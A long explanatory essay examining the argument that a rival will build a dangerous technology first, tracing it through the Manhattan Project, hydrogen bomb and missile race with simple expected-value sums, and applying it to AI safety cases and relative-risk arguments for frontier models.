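# The argument that an adversary will build it first, from the Manhattan Project to AI

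## The argument and the events in which it was used

The race argument is the claim that a country or company should build a dangerous technology, or build it faster, because a rival will otherwise have it first. American scientists and officials cited Nazi Germany as the rival to justify the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. They later cited the Soviet Union to justify the hydrogen bomb and then the build-up of long-range nuclear missiles that began in the 1950s.

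Officials stated the argument plainly at the time. Truman's *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, issued on 6 August 1945, described the British and American work as a "race of discovery against the Germans". The statement, which Teaching American History reproduces as *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, also said that by 1942 the Americans knew the Germans "were working feverishly" to turn atomic energy into a weapon. In September 1955 the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy, applied the same reasoning to missiles. In a decision that appears in the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960), the council warned of the "gravest" consequences if the Soviet Union were to have such a missile well before the United States. It cited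 "known Soviet progress" and gave the American missile "the highest priority above all others".

The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, a project given exceptional money and priority so that it can finish as early as possible. In its most expensive year it took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that compares the project with the missile build-up.

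### The five premises

The race argument depends on five claims about the world. People who accept it often state only one or two of them.

1. The rival can build the weapon. This takes scientific knowledge, but also materials, industry, money and enough time. It can also be a matter of numbers: in a 1955 discussion whose record NASA holds, the defence official Donald Quarles doubted that the Soviet Union would have enough sufficiently accurate missiles before 1960, though he still wanted the American programme to have priority.

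2. The rival is building it. A state may be able to build a weapon and decide against it. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for that reason ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Are you really in a race?* points out that President Nixon had in fact renounced such weapons in 1969 and closed the American programme.

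3. The rival's having it first would be disastrous. How bad it would be depends on what the weapon can do, how long the rival would be alone in having it, and what the rival would want to do with it. A lead of a few months matters a great deal if the weapon can end a war in a week, and much less if it cannot.

4. Our building prevents or blunts that disaster. Finishing first is one way. Another is deterrence, where the rival holds back from using the weapon because it expects retaliation in kind. Both depend on timing, since a weapon that arrives after the danger has passed prevents nothing.

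5. The risks we add are smaller than those we remove. A new weapon brings the possibility of accidents, of theft of the designs, of its use by the country that built it, and of a faster programme on the other side. Building early also brings forward the date from which everybody has to live with it.

A little arithmetic shows how these claims bear on one another. Let *p* be the chance that the rival gets the weapon first if we hold back, *H* the harm that would follow, *f* the share of that harm that our own building would remove, and *R* the expected harm that our building adds. Building is then the safer course if

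*p* × *f* × *H* > *R*.

The rival's ability and activity determine *p*, and the other three premises concern *H*, *f* and the comparison with *R*. Suppose *H* is 100 on some scale of harm, building would remove half of it, and the rival has a one in ten chance of building first. The left side is then 5, so an added risk of 2 looks worth taking. If better intelligence lowers the estimated chance to one in a hundred, the left side falls to 0.5 and the same added risk is too high.

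So if the potential harm is great enough, a defender of the argument has to show only a modest chance that the rival is building the technology. People insure their houses for the same reason, though they do not expect them to burn down. Information about the rival is highly valuable because a change in *p* can reverse the answer, even partway through a project. A belief about a rival may be reasonable on one year's evidence and unreasonable on a later year's, and a reasonable belief may still turn out to be false. Anyone reading the historical record therefore has to consider both what was true and what people had reason to think.

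### The weapons, and why being first seemed decisive

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting the nuclei, or cores, of heavy atoms. When a neutron, one of the particles in a nucleus, hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus can break in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons split other nuclei. In a large and dense enough lump of material, this chain reaction multiplies so fast that it is over in about a millionth of a second. Getting the material is the hard part, because less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which takes enormous plants to separate, and plutonium has to come from a nuclear reactor.

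A news report of 6 August 1945, reprinted in the Baltimore Nonviolence Center's *on this day first atomic bomb dropped* (2010), put the power of the Hiroshima bomb at more than 20,000 tons of TNT, or the load of 2,000 B-29 bombers. Later estimates are nearer 15,000 tons, which does not much change the comparison. One aircraft could now do as much damage as a very large fleet, and a country without the bomb could not retaliate in kind. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a famous whistleblower, as writing that the thought of a German monopoly, "even a temporary one", drove the Manhattan Project scientists.

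A hydrogen bomb adds a second stage. Its main fuel is hydrogen in heavy forms, whose nuclei release energy when they join together, a process called fusion. Fusion needs extreme heat, and Nave, in *Thermonuclear Explosions*, explains that the only way anyone found to reach that heat in a weapon was to set off a fission bomb, which warms and compresses the fuel. The process then runs partly in reverse. Fusion gives off neutrons, these split the atoms of a uranium layer around the fuel, and that last step generally supplies more than half of the total yield, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?*

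In 1949, American officials argued over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which they called "the Super". Those who wanted it feared a period in which the Soviet Union would have hydrogen bombs and the United States would have only smaller fission bombs. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, had the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts that at about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb and describes the possible yield as theoretically limitless. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the yield, so a bomb with 700 times the yield flattens about 80 times the area, which is still enough to destroy the largest city.

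An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a warhead above the atmosphere and lets it fall on a target thousands of miles away. Early missiles could lift only a limited weight and might land miles from their targets. The hydrogen bomb made ICBMs practical because it allowed a warhead light enough to lift and powerful enough to make up for the inaccuracy. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* records that the United States began to develop its first ICBM, the Atlas, in 1954, once officials understood that such warheads were possible.

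The speed of long-range missiles alarmed planners. In 1955 Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, told his superiors in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)* to expect a missile with a yield of several megatons (millions of tons of TNT), a range of about 5,500 miles and a flight time of about thirty minutes. The target country would have at most fifteen minutes' warning, and a defence would be "extremely difficult, if possible". American retaliation then depended on bombers kept at a limited number of airfields. A country with enough missiles might destroy most of the bombers on the ground and so escape the retaliation that was supposed to deter it. It could then attack or threaten to attack.

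In each of these cases, people feared a period when only the adversary had the weapon. Two countries with the same weapon could deter each other, but a country that had it alone, even for a year or two, might be able to win a war or dictate terms before the other caught up.

### The security dilemma

Fear of such a gap can produce an arms race. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. John Herz introduced the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in a 1978 article.

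Two governments can enter an arms race even if neither wants to attack. One cannot know the other's intentions, so it builds a weapon as a precaution. The other cannot tell whether the weapon is a precaution or a preparation for war, so it builds one too. The first government then takes its rival's arming as proof that it was right to start. Both have spent money without becoming safer. The problem is worst when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones and when whoever strikes first has the advantage. Long-range nuclear missiles come close to meeting both conditions.

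This affects the race argument in two ways. The rival may start building because we did, in which case its programme is poor evidence that we had to build. The rival's response is also one of the risks we add, which are *R* in the formula above. But not every arms race is a security dilemma. Some governments do mean to attack, and a state gains nothing by holding back to reassure one of them. The race argument is most persuasive against such a rival, which is why so much of the dispute over its use has been about what the rival wanted.

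### The chronology, 1938 to 1961

The events in which American officials relied on the argument fall within twenty-three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, discover nuclear fission. |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter that warns President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland. |
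| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt approves the American atomic programme. |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders. |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima, and Nagasaki three days later. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 31 January 1950 | President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb. |
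| 1957 | The Soviet Union tests an ICBM and, on 4 October, launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. |
| 1961 | A new American intelligence estimate ends official belief in the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs. |

Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb program two months before the United States entered the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima thirteen weeks after Germany surrendered, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years later. Sputnik itself was harmless, but a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, and the American public recognized this at once.

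### The argument in AI

The race argument is now used in AI as a reason to build. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China were to pull ahead, "then nothing else matters". *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes this remark and disputes it. The race argument also appears as a relative-risk argument that releasing an AI model is acceptable because rivals' models create similar risk anyway, even if nobody has shown the model to be safe.

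A demonstration of safety is usually called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) A safety case has to include an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's example, the objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. A list of test results would not be enough, because the developer has to explain why they mean that the risk is acceptable. Until the developer does so convincingly, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe.

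Regulators and companies in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Safety cases for AI are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star".

The relative-risk argument replaces this fixed standard with a comparison. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) analyse a version in which a company weakens the safeguards on its model because a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The company has to show that the competitor's model is as capable, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Suppose that models already on the market create a 1% chance of some disaster each year, and that a new model would raise it to 1.01%. A company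 might call the added chance of one in ten thousand negligible beside the existing risk. If the disaster would kill a thousand people, however, that added chance is a thousand times the limit in the safety case above.

Risk comparisons are also used outside AI. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it unusual to use a competitor as the baseline, and they doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because another airline had killed more passengers.

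The relative-risk argument also rests on a weaker claim than the race argument it came from. People who wanted the atomic bomb argued that building it would make their country safer than holding back would. A company that relies on relative risk only has to argue that its model doesn't make things much worse.

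## The case for building the bomb before Germany

Refugees from Hitler's Europe were among the first to make the race argument to Allied governments. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wanted to alert Roosevelt and went to Albert Einstein, whose name the president would know. Szilard most likely wrote the letter that Einstein signed in August 1939, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

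In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), Einstein and Szilard told the president that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium would almost certainly be achieved soon. They considered a bomb "much less certain". If one worked, it could destroy a whole port when carried in by boat, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They asked only for an official who would keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help to find money for experiments.

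The letter's evidence about Germany took up its last two sentences. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, worked at an institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating some of the American work on uranium, which might explain why the government had acted so early. The export ban was real, and *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016) traces it to a conference that German officials held in Berlin on 29 April 1939. But a government that wanted uranium for power stations, or wanted to keep it from others, might have done the same. The letter called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action", which was about as much as the evidence supported.

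### Why the fear was reasonable

Physicists outside Germany had good reason to think it could build a bomb. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission there, and anyone could read the early papers. Many people in the field considered Werner Heisenberg, who had stayed in Germany, the best physicist alive. Several of those who later worked on the Manhattan Project had studied or worked with him, and Preston attributes their alarm partly to their confidence in his ability.

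Germany also controlled the Czechoslovak uranium mines, and when it occupied Norway in 1940 it gained the main source of heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, notes that the Germans had devoted a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to uranium research since the spring of 1940.

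When the war began, German scientists stopped exchanging results with colleagues in the West. In May 1940 American newspapers carried a rumour that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop all other research. The silence was poor evidence either way, because a country at war would keep this work secret whether it was building a bomb or only studying reactors, but it meant that nobody abroad could rule a bomb out.

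### Frisch, Peierls and the need for a counter-threat

In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, would have the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite, and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. A pound was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb held about 140 pounds of uranium), and the mistake made a bomb look easier to build, for Germany as well as for Britain.

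In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of a uranium bomb, but they argued that Britain should start work on one anyway. The theory was public, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was working on such a weapon, and the British might not find out because a plant to separate the uranium might be too small to attract attention. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, and "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separating enough uranium would take several months even if all went well, so it would be too late to start once Britain knew that Germany had the bomb.

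Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to start producing the bomb even if nobody intended to attack with it. They thought Britain might find it unsuitable for use because the radioactivity would kill large numbers of civilians. But they argued that Britain needed a bomb soon enough that Germany could not use its own without fear of retaliation, even if Germany finished first.

The lead time gives the argument its force, since a country that waits for proof may get it too late to act. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because if a hidden plant looks the same from abroad as no plant, finding nothing is little reassurance, and a government could keep building for years without any sign of a rival. But a project meant to guard against a German bomb could also make one more likely. Frisch and Peierls thought it possible that no one in Germany had yet connected uranium separation with a bomb,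 and warned that a rumour of British interest "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

### The MAUD report

The British government gave the idea to a committee of scientists code-named MAUD. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported its findings that July. Its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but they now expected a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant costing around £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first might be ready by the end of 1943.

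The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water. It thought heavy water was unlikely to be of immediate use in the war, but warned that its own approach would occur to "any capable physicist".

Much of the committee's case had nothing to do with Germany. It argued that the new explosive would be cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same damage, save bombing flights, and have a large effect on morale. Even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, the effort would not be wasted, "since no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" so decisive. That last reason would apply to any future rival, so it could still hold after Germany's defeat.

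The report had its main effect in the United States, where most of the work so far had been on nuclear power. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission explosives might within a few years become "the predominant factor in military action". Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed Roosevelt's wartime science office, sent the committee's report to the president on 27 November. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, after the United States had entered the war and Bush had started the engineering studies.

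In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), dated 9 March, Bush wrote that the two sides might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had "taken no definite steps toward finding out". He also reported that the explosive looked more powerful than he had thought, that a bomb would need less of it, and that production seemed more certain.

### Conant's warning of May 1942

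James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, was Bush's chief adviser on the project. By the spring of 1942 he had four ways of making the explosive to choose from. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using gaseous diffusion, electromagnets or centrifuges. The fourth made plutonium in a reactor. None was clearly ahead. He could pursue one and risk ending up with no bomb, or pursue all four at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

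In *Conant & the Bomb*, Hershberg quotes the argument Conant sent to Bush. Because several methods now looked likely to work, Conant thought the chance that Germany would eventually succeed had become "very high". He reasoned that the Germans had started in 1939 with the same facts, and if they were hard at work they could be up to a year ahead, "but hardly more". He warned that a dozen bombs on England might make an invasion possible, and that "three months' delay might be fatal."

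So progress on the American project made Conant more worried about the German one. Because the physics is the same in both countries, American progress was a good reason to raise the estimate of what Germany could do. It was much weaker evidence that Germany had decided to spend the money, and on that Conant had only fragments: British intelligence that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water, reports from 1940 that German scientists were studying the problem, and intercepted instructions showing that German agents in America were asking about atomic weapons. The heavy water was more significant than it had been a year earlier, because a reactor that used it could make plutonium, which was now one of the four American routes to a bomb.

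Conant also said that the need for haste, and for "betting heavily", would be much less if the military thought that a dozen or two bombs would only supplement other weapons. Besides Germany, he considered how scientists would react, telling Bush that those whose favourite method lost its funding might complain in public. But Hershberg judges that fear of German competition remained the main argument for an all-out programme. Roosevelt approved work on all four methods on 17 June 1942, asking only, "Do you have the money?" In a later interview with the writer Groueff, Conant denied that the recommendation had been his and attributed it to a panel.

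J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, put the argument more bluntly to his fellow physicist I. I. Rabi. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes him as writing that he did not think "the Nazis allow us the option" of not doing the work.

### The decision as an inequality

Oppenheimer's remark suggests that there was nothing to weigh. Conant's memorandum shows that there was, and one can write the comparison down. Let *p*₀ be the chance that Germany gets a monopoly of the bomb if the Allies do not build, and *p*₁ the chance if they do. *H* is the harm that a German monopoly would cause. *C* is everything the project costs, including money, scarce scientists and the risks it adds. The Allies should build if

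(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*.

The difference *p*₀ − *p*₁ replaces *p* × *f* from the earlier formula, and *C* is the earlier *R* plus the ordinary costs. *p*₁ is above zero because Germany might finish well ahead even if the Allies tried their hardest.

Here is the sum for 1942, with figures that are purely illustrative. Put the chance of a German monopoly at 0.30 without an Allied project and 0.05 with one. Set *H* at 100 and *C* at 10. Then

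(0.30 − 0.05) × 100 = 25,

which is well above 10. The Allies should build, although on these figures there is a 70 per cent chance that Germany would never have had a monopoly anyway.

The conclusion holds even with a good deal of error in *p*₀. If the project always removes five-sixths of the danger, as it does here, *p*₀ can fall to 0.12 before the two sides are equal. A sceptic in 1942 would have had to show that a German monopoly was quite unlikely, and nobody in Washington or London had the information to do that. The harm was also hard to exaggerate, since Germany had already overrun most of Europe and Conant could describe how a few bombs might defeat Britain.

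Conant's choice was about speed. Suppose that backing a single method would have cost 7 and left a 0.12 chance of a German monopoly, while backing all four would have cost 10 and lowered that chance to 0.05. If a German monopoly counts as a harm of 100 in the same units, spending 3 more reduces expected harm by 7. Each shortcut can be judged the same way, by weighing the time saved against the added danger.

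Critics can most easily challenge the calculation by disputing the value of *C*. If *C* includes a share of the harm from every later nuclear arsenal, it might well be 30 instead of 10, and the project would then fail the test. The documents of 1940 to 1942 contain little about such harm. The MAUD Committee even counted possession of the bomb after the war as a benefit.

Even the ordinary costs were hard to foresee. The committee's estimate of £5 million, about $20 million at the time, covered a single plant. The whole Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, by Preston's figures, and employed more than 150,000 people. The United States could afford that, which is one reason such a large error did not undermine the case for building the bomb.

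### What the project accepted for the sake of speed

In November 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the plutonium work at the University of Chicago, mentioned to Conant that his team was building the first reactor under the stands of the university's football stadium. The plan had been to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute had held up construction there. Conant's face reportedly turned white. According to Hershberg, Conant thought it was too late to stop the experiment on safety grounds.

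The reactor first ran on 2 December, at half a watt and with neutron-absorbing rods to shut it down, and it harmed nobody. The physicists had calculated that they could control it, but no one had ever run a reactor before, and they tried it in the middle of a large city because moving it would have delayed the work.

The factories carried a different kind of risk. A manufacturer would normally prove a process in a small plant before paying for a large one. The bomb's designers could not fully do this because, as the MAUD Committee had pointed out, uranium below the critical size does not explode, so they could not test a small bomb. They could have tested the production methods in sequence, but they chose to overlap the stages. After June 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, reported progress on the design and construction of several methods together. The government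 was already acquiring a site in Tennessee for plants whose processes had not yet worked at full scale.

Plutonium was the boldest of these bets, since no one had yet made enough of it to see. In the autumn Conant received conflicting estimates of how much impurity would spoil it for a bomb, and he ordered a review of the whole Chicago programme. Compton wrote to him that this was a time for faith, and Conant answered that they needed works. He told Compton that he would hate the record to show that "under the enthusiasm of the chase American scientists lost their critical acumen". By then the project had dropped only one method, the centrifuge, in late October, and its supporters fought the decision for a long time.

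These gambles mostly risked money, and backing several methods at once protected against the failure of any one. The reactor in Chicago is harder to defend that way, because the people who lived near the stadium did not know about it and had no say.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised a much larger danger. A fission bomb would make the air around it so hot that nitrogen nuclei might fuse. The energy released would heat more air and cause more fusion. If the heat built up faster than it escaped, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

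Oppenheimer took a train to see Compton at his holiday home in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports Compton's later recollection that they agreed on the need for further experiments. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to press ahead with the project and try to work out the risk as they went because they feared that German scientists were working on a bomb.

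Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon found that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the full argument in 1946, after the bombs had been used. Hot air loses energy as radiation, which escapes through the cooler air around it. Even assuming that nitrogen would fuse much more readily than they expected, the three calculated that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

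At the first test, in July 1945, the scientists had a strong theoretical argument but no direct experimental check on it, because no one had measured the fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke describe how experimenters at Oak Ridge measured them in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes this letter on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, thinks Teller had a reason to play up the earlier doubt, since he was reassuring a colleague about the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein also points out that the 1946 paper ends by calling further work "highly desirable".

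### The "three in a million" threshold

According to many accounts, Compton also said he would stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and the calculations came out just below that. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck was writing some seventeen years after the event, and she paraphrased the threshold. The line she attributes to Compton, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, doesn't include a number.

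Later writers have also garbled it. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's article.

Very probably, no one calculated such a number. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the 1946 analysis and found no estimate of the probability of catastrophe, nor any result from which to derive one. The analysis compares energy gained with energy lost, and on its assumptions the reaction always dies out. The remaining risk is that those assumptions are wrong, and this kind of calculation cannot measure that risk.

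Bethe gave two accounts of where the figure came from. He told Horgan that Buck had misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent leans towards thinking Compton did say it, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with the planet. This is reasonable, but still a guess. The anecdote is fair evidence that Compton thought some risks too great to take even against Hitler, but not that the project had a numerical safety limit in 1942 or that a calculation met one.

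Suppose the threshold was real nonetheless. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. In the illustrative sum for 1942, the project is ahead by 15 units, a gain of 25 minus a loss of 10. A risk of three in a million would cancel that advantage only if the end of humanity were about 50,000 times as bad as a German monopoly. Some people would consider it even worse than that, and for them the threshold was too lax. Compton and his colleagues decided the matter among themselves, and Kent's broader complaint is that physicists have continued to decide such questions by private standards.

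### Would there have been a bomb without the German project?

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Mark Walker, a historian of German wartime science, finds it "difficult to imagine" that the United States would have spent so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German uranium project and credible reports of it. Without that threat, he concludes, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. He attributes the German project's influence to how the Allies perceived it, not to what the Germans achieved.

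The documents of 1942 support Walker on the timing. Conant needed the German threat to justify pursuing four methods instead of one, and a single method, or a start a year later, would probably have meant no bomb by August 1945. The documents do not show that the bomb would never have been built. The MAUD Committee wanted one for several other reasons, and any large state could have used the physics. *Are you really in a race?*, which treats the race as an illusion, suggests that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Nobody can test that figure, but like Walker's claim, it concerns when the weapons came.

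If Walker is right, the race argument had enormous consequences and rested on a belief about Germany that turned out to be largely mistaken. Einstein later called his letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. Preston also thinks the belief was mistaken but finds the Allied effort "wholly understandable" given what people knew at the time.

Preston's way of judging the decision is better. The people who made it had to act before they could know whether the German threat was real. Building the bomb against a threat that did not exist would waste money and bring forward a terrible weapon, but failing to build it against a real one would be far worse, because it might hand Europe to Hitler for good. The case for starting was strong on any estimate of the German threat that an informed person could have defended in early 1942.

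The weakness in this defence is that "what was known" depended partly on how hard anyone had looked. Suppose there was an even chance in 1942 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and so could not gain a monopoly. For the overall chance of a German monopoly to be 0.30 without an Allied project and 0.05 with one, the chances if Germany did have a serious programme must have been 0.60 and 0.10. Building without knowing has an expected loss of 15, made up of 10 for the project and 5 for the remaining danger. A government that could find out first would lose nothing if there was no German programme, because it would not build. If there was one, it would build and face an expected loss of 20. The average is 10, so on these figures the knowledge was worth 5, or half the cost of the project.

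Real intelligence would have been less reliable than that, and the Allies could not safely have delayed building the bomb while they waited for it. But they could have gathered intelligence while they built. Two years before Bush told Roosevelt that he had taken no steps to find out, Frisch and Peierls had listed some things to investigate: German purchases of uranium abroad, the working of the Czechoslovak mines, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

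## What the Allies knew about the German project, and when

If the Allies had searched harder in 1942, they would have found a research project but no bomb programme. About a hundred German scientists worked on nuclear fission during the war, in a loose network of laboratories called the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. In the first half of 1942 the German army and then the armaments minister reviewed this work, and neither made it a crash programme.

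### The German decisions of 1942

The army's weapons office had run the German uranium project since the start of the war. In December 1941, as the campaign in Russia went wrong, the office was under orders to stop any research that would not produce results in time for use. It reviewed the uranium work in February 1942. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) examines the report the office prepared for this review. In the report's opening and closing pages, the office praised plutonium as a possible explosive. The technical chapters between them draw on 140 secret papers but contain no work on plutonium and nothing on how a bomb would function. The army handed the project to the Reich Research Council, which had run it before the war.

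Early in June, Heisenberg and other physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and a group of generals and admirals. According to Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, they told Speer that nuclear energy had great promise but that there was little chance of a bomb in time for the war. Speer encouraged them to continue because of the long-range possibilities, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in The New York Review of Books (1992), but spent the large sums on the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues put the cost of the V-2 at 2 billion marks and the uranium project's wartime budget at about 10 million. They estimate that 2 billion marks was about as large a burden on the German economy as $2 billion was on the American one, so the Manhattan Project was about two hundred times as large an effort as the German uranium project.

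The Germans continued with small reactor experiments. In the spring of 1942, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel built a reactor in Leipzig with 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, and it multiplied neutrons slightly. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago reached the same stage that summer. By December, Fermi's group had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, using about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide and 350 tons of graphite. The last German experiment, in the spring of 1945, used 1.4 tons of heavy water and did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction.

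Even a working reactor of that size would have been a long way from a bomb. Reactors that run on natural uranium make about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started in 1944 with more than four times as much heavy water as the last German one, ran at 0.3 megawatts. To make the 6 kilograms of plutonium in a Nagasaki-type bomb, it would have needed

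6,000 ÷ (0.75 × 0.3) ≈ 26,700 days,

or about 73 years. Claims that Germany nevertheless tested a bomb have nothing behind them, since the Allied investigators, as Popp and colleagues note, found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development.

### Why Germany did not try

Time and resources mostly explain why Germany did not build a bomb. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, because the American separation plants cost about $1.2 billion and similar plants in Germany would have been easy to bomb. They think a few plutonium bombs were just conceivable by 1944 if a determined project had begun by mid-1940. But Germany had just defeated France and did not seem to need a new weapon. By the time it needed one, the army wanted weapons that would be ready within months.

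No one in Germany wrote a technical assessment like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, and they consider the lack of such a document the most important reason, because without one no official could responsibly commit a large part of the war economy. Walker, whom they quote, thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what one means by "try". He says the Nazi state made no industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists but agree that there was no industrial effort. That agreement matters more to the race argument, since a rival without factories is years from a bomb however keen its physicists are.

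The most disputed explanation is that the German physicists held back for moral reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), which follows the writer Thomas Powers, holds that they "just quietly dragged their feet" to keep the bomb from Hitler. Some of them said much the same after the war, when it was in their interest to say so. The best test of this claim is what they said to one another when they thought nobody else was listening.

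### The recordings at Farm Hall

In the second half of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and hid microphones in the rooms. When one of them wondered whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were "not as cute as all that". The British government kept the transcripts secret until 1992, when Bernstein published his edited version.

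On the evening of 6 August the scientists heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. Hahn asked him how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and Heisenberg answered that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain it pure. His rough estimate was then about a ton, many times what the Hiroshima bomb held. He was able to do the physics once he had a reason to, and a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a figure of 16 kilograms.

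Walker warns against reading too much into that first evening, because the scientists had very little information about the bomb and badly wanted to believe that nobody had outdone them. Bernstein adds that the army had been using a working figure of about a hundred kilograms, so somebody in Germany had made a better estimate than Heisenberg's. Still, the surprise is hard to explain if the project's leading theorist had spent the war trying to design a bomb.

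Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close colleague, offered the moral explanation the same night, saying that the physicists had not wanted to do it "on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later told a colleague privately that the claim was absurd, because it might be true of Weizsäcker "but not for all of us". Bagge also remembered a meeting in September 1939 where two senior physicists had insisted that the work must be done. Weizsäcker himself said that evening that they had all been convinced a bomb could not be finished during the war.

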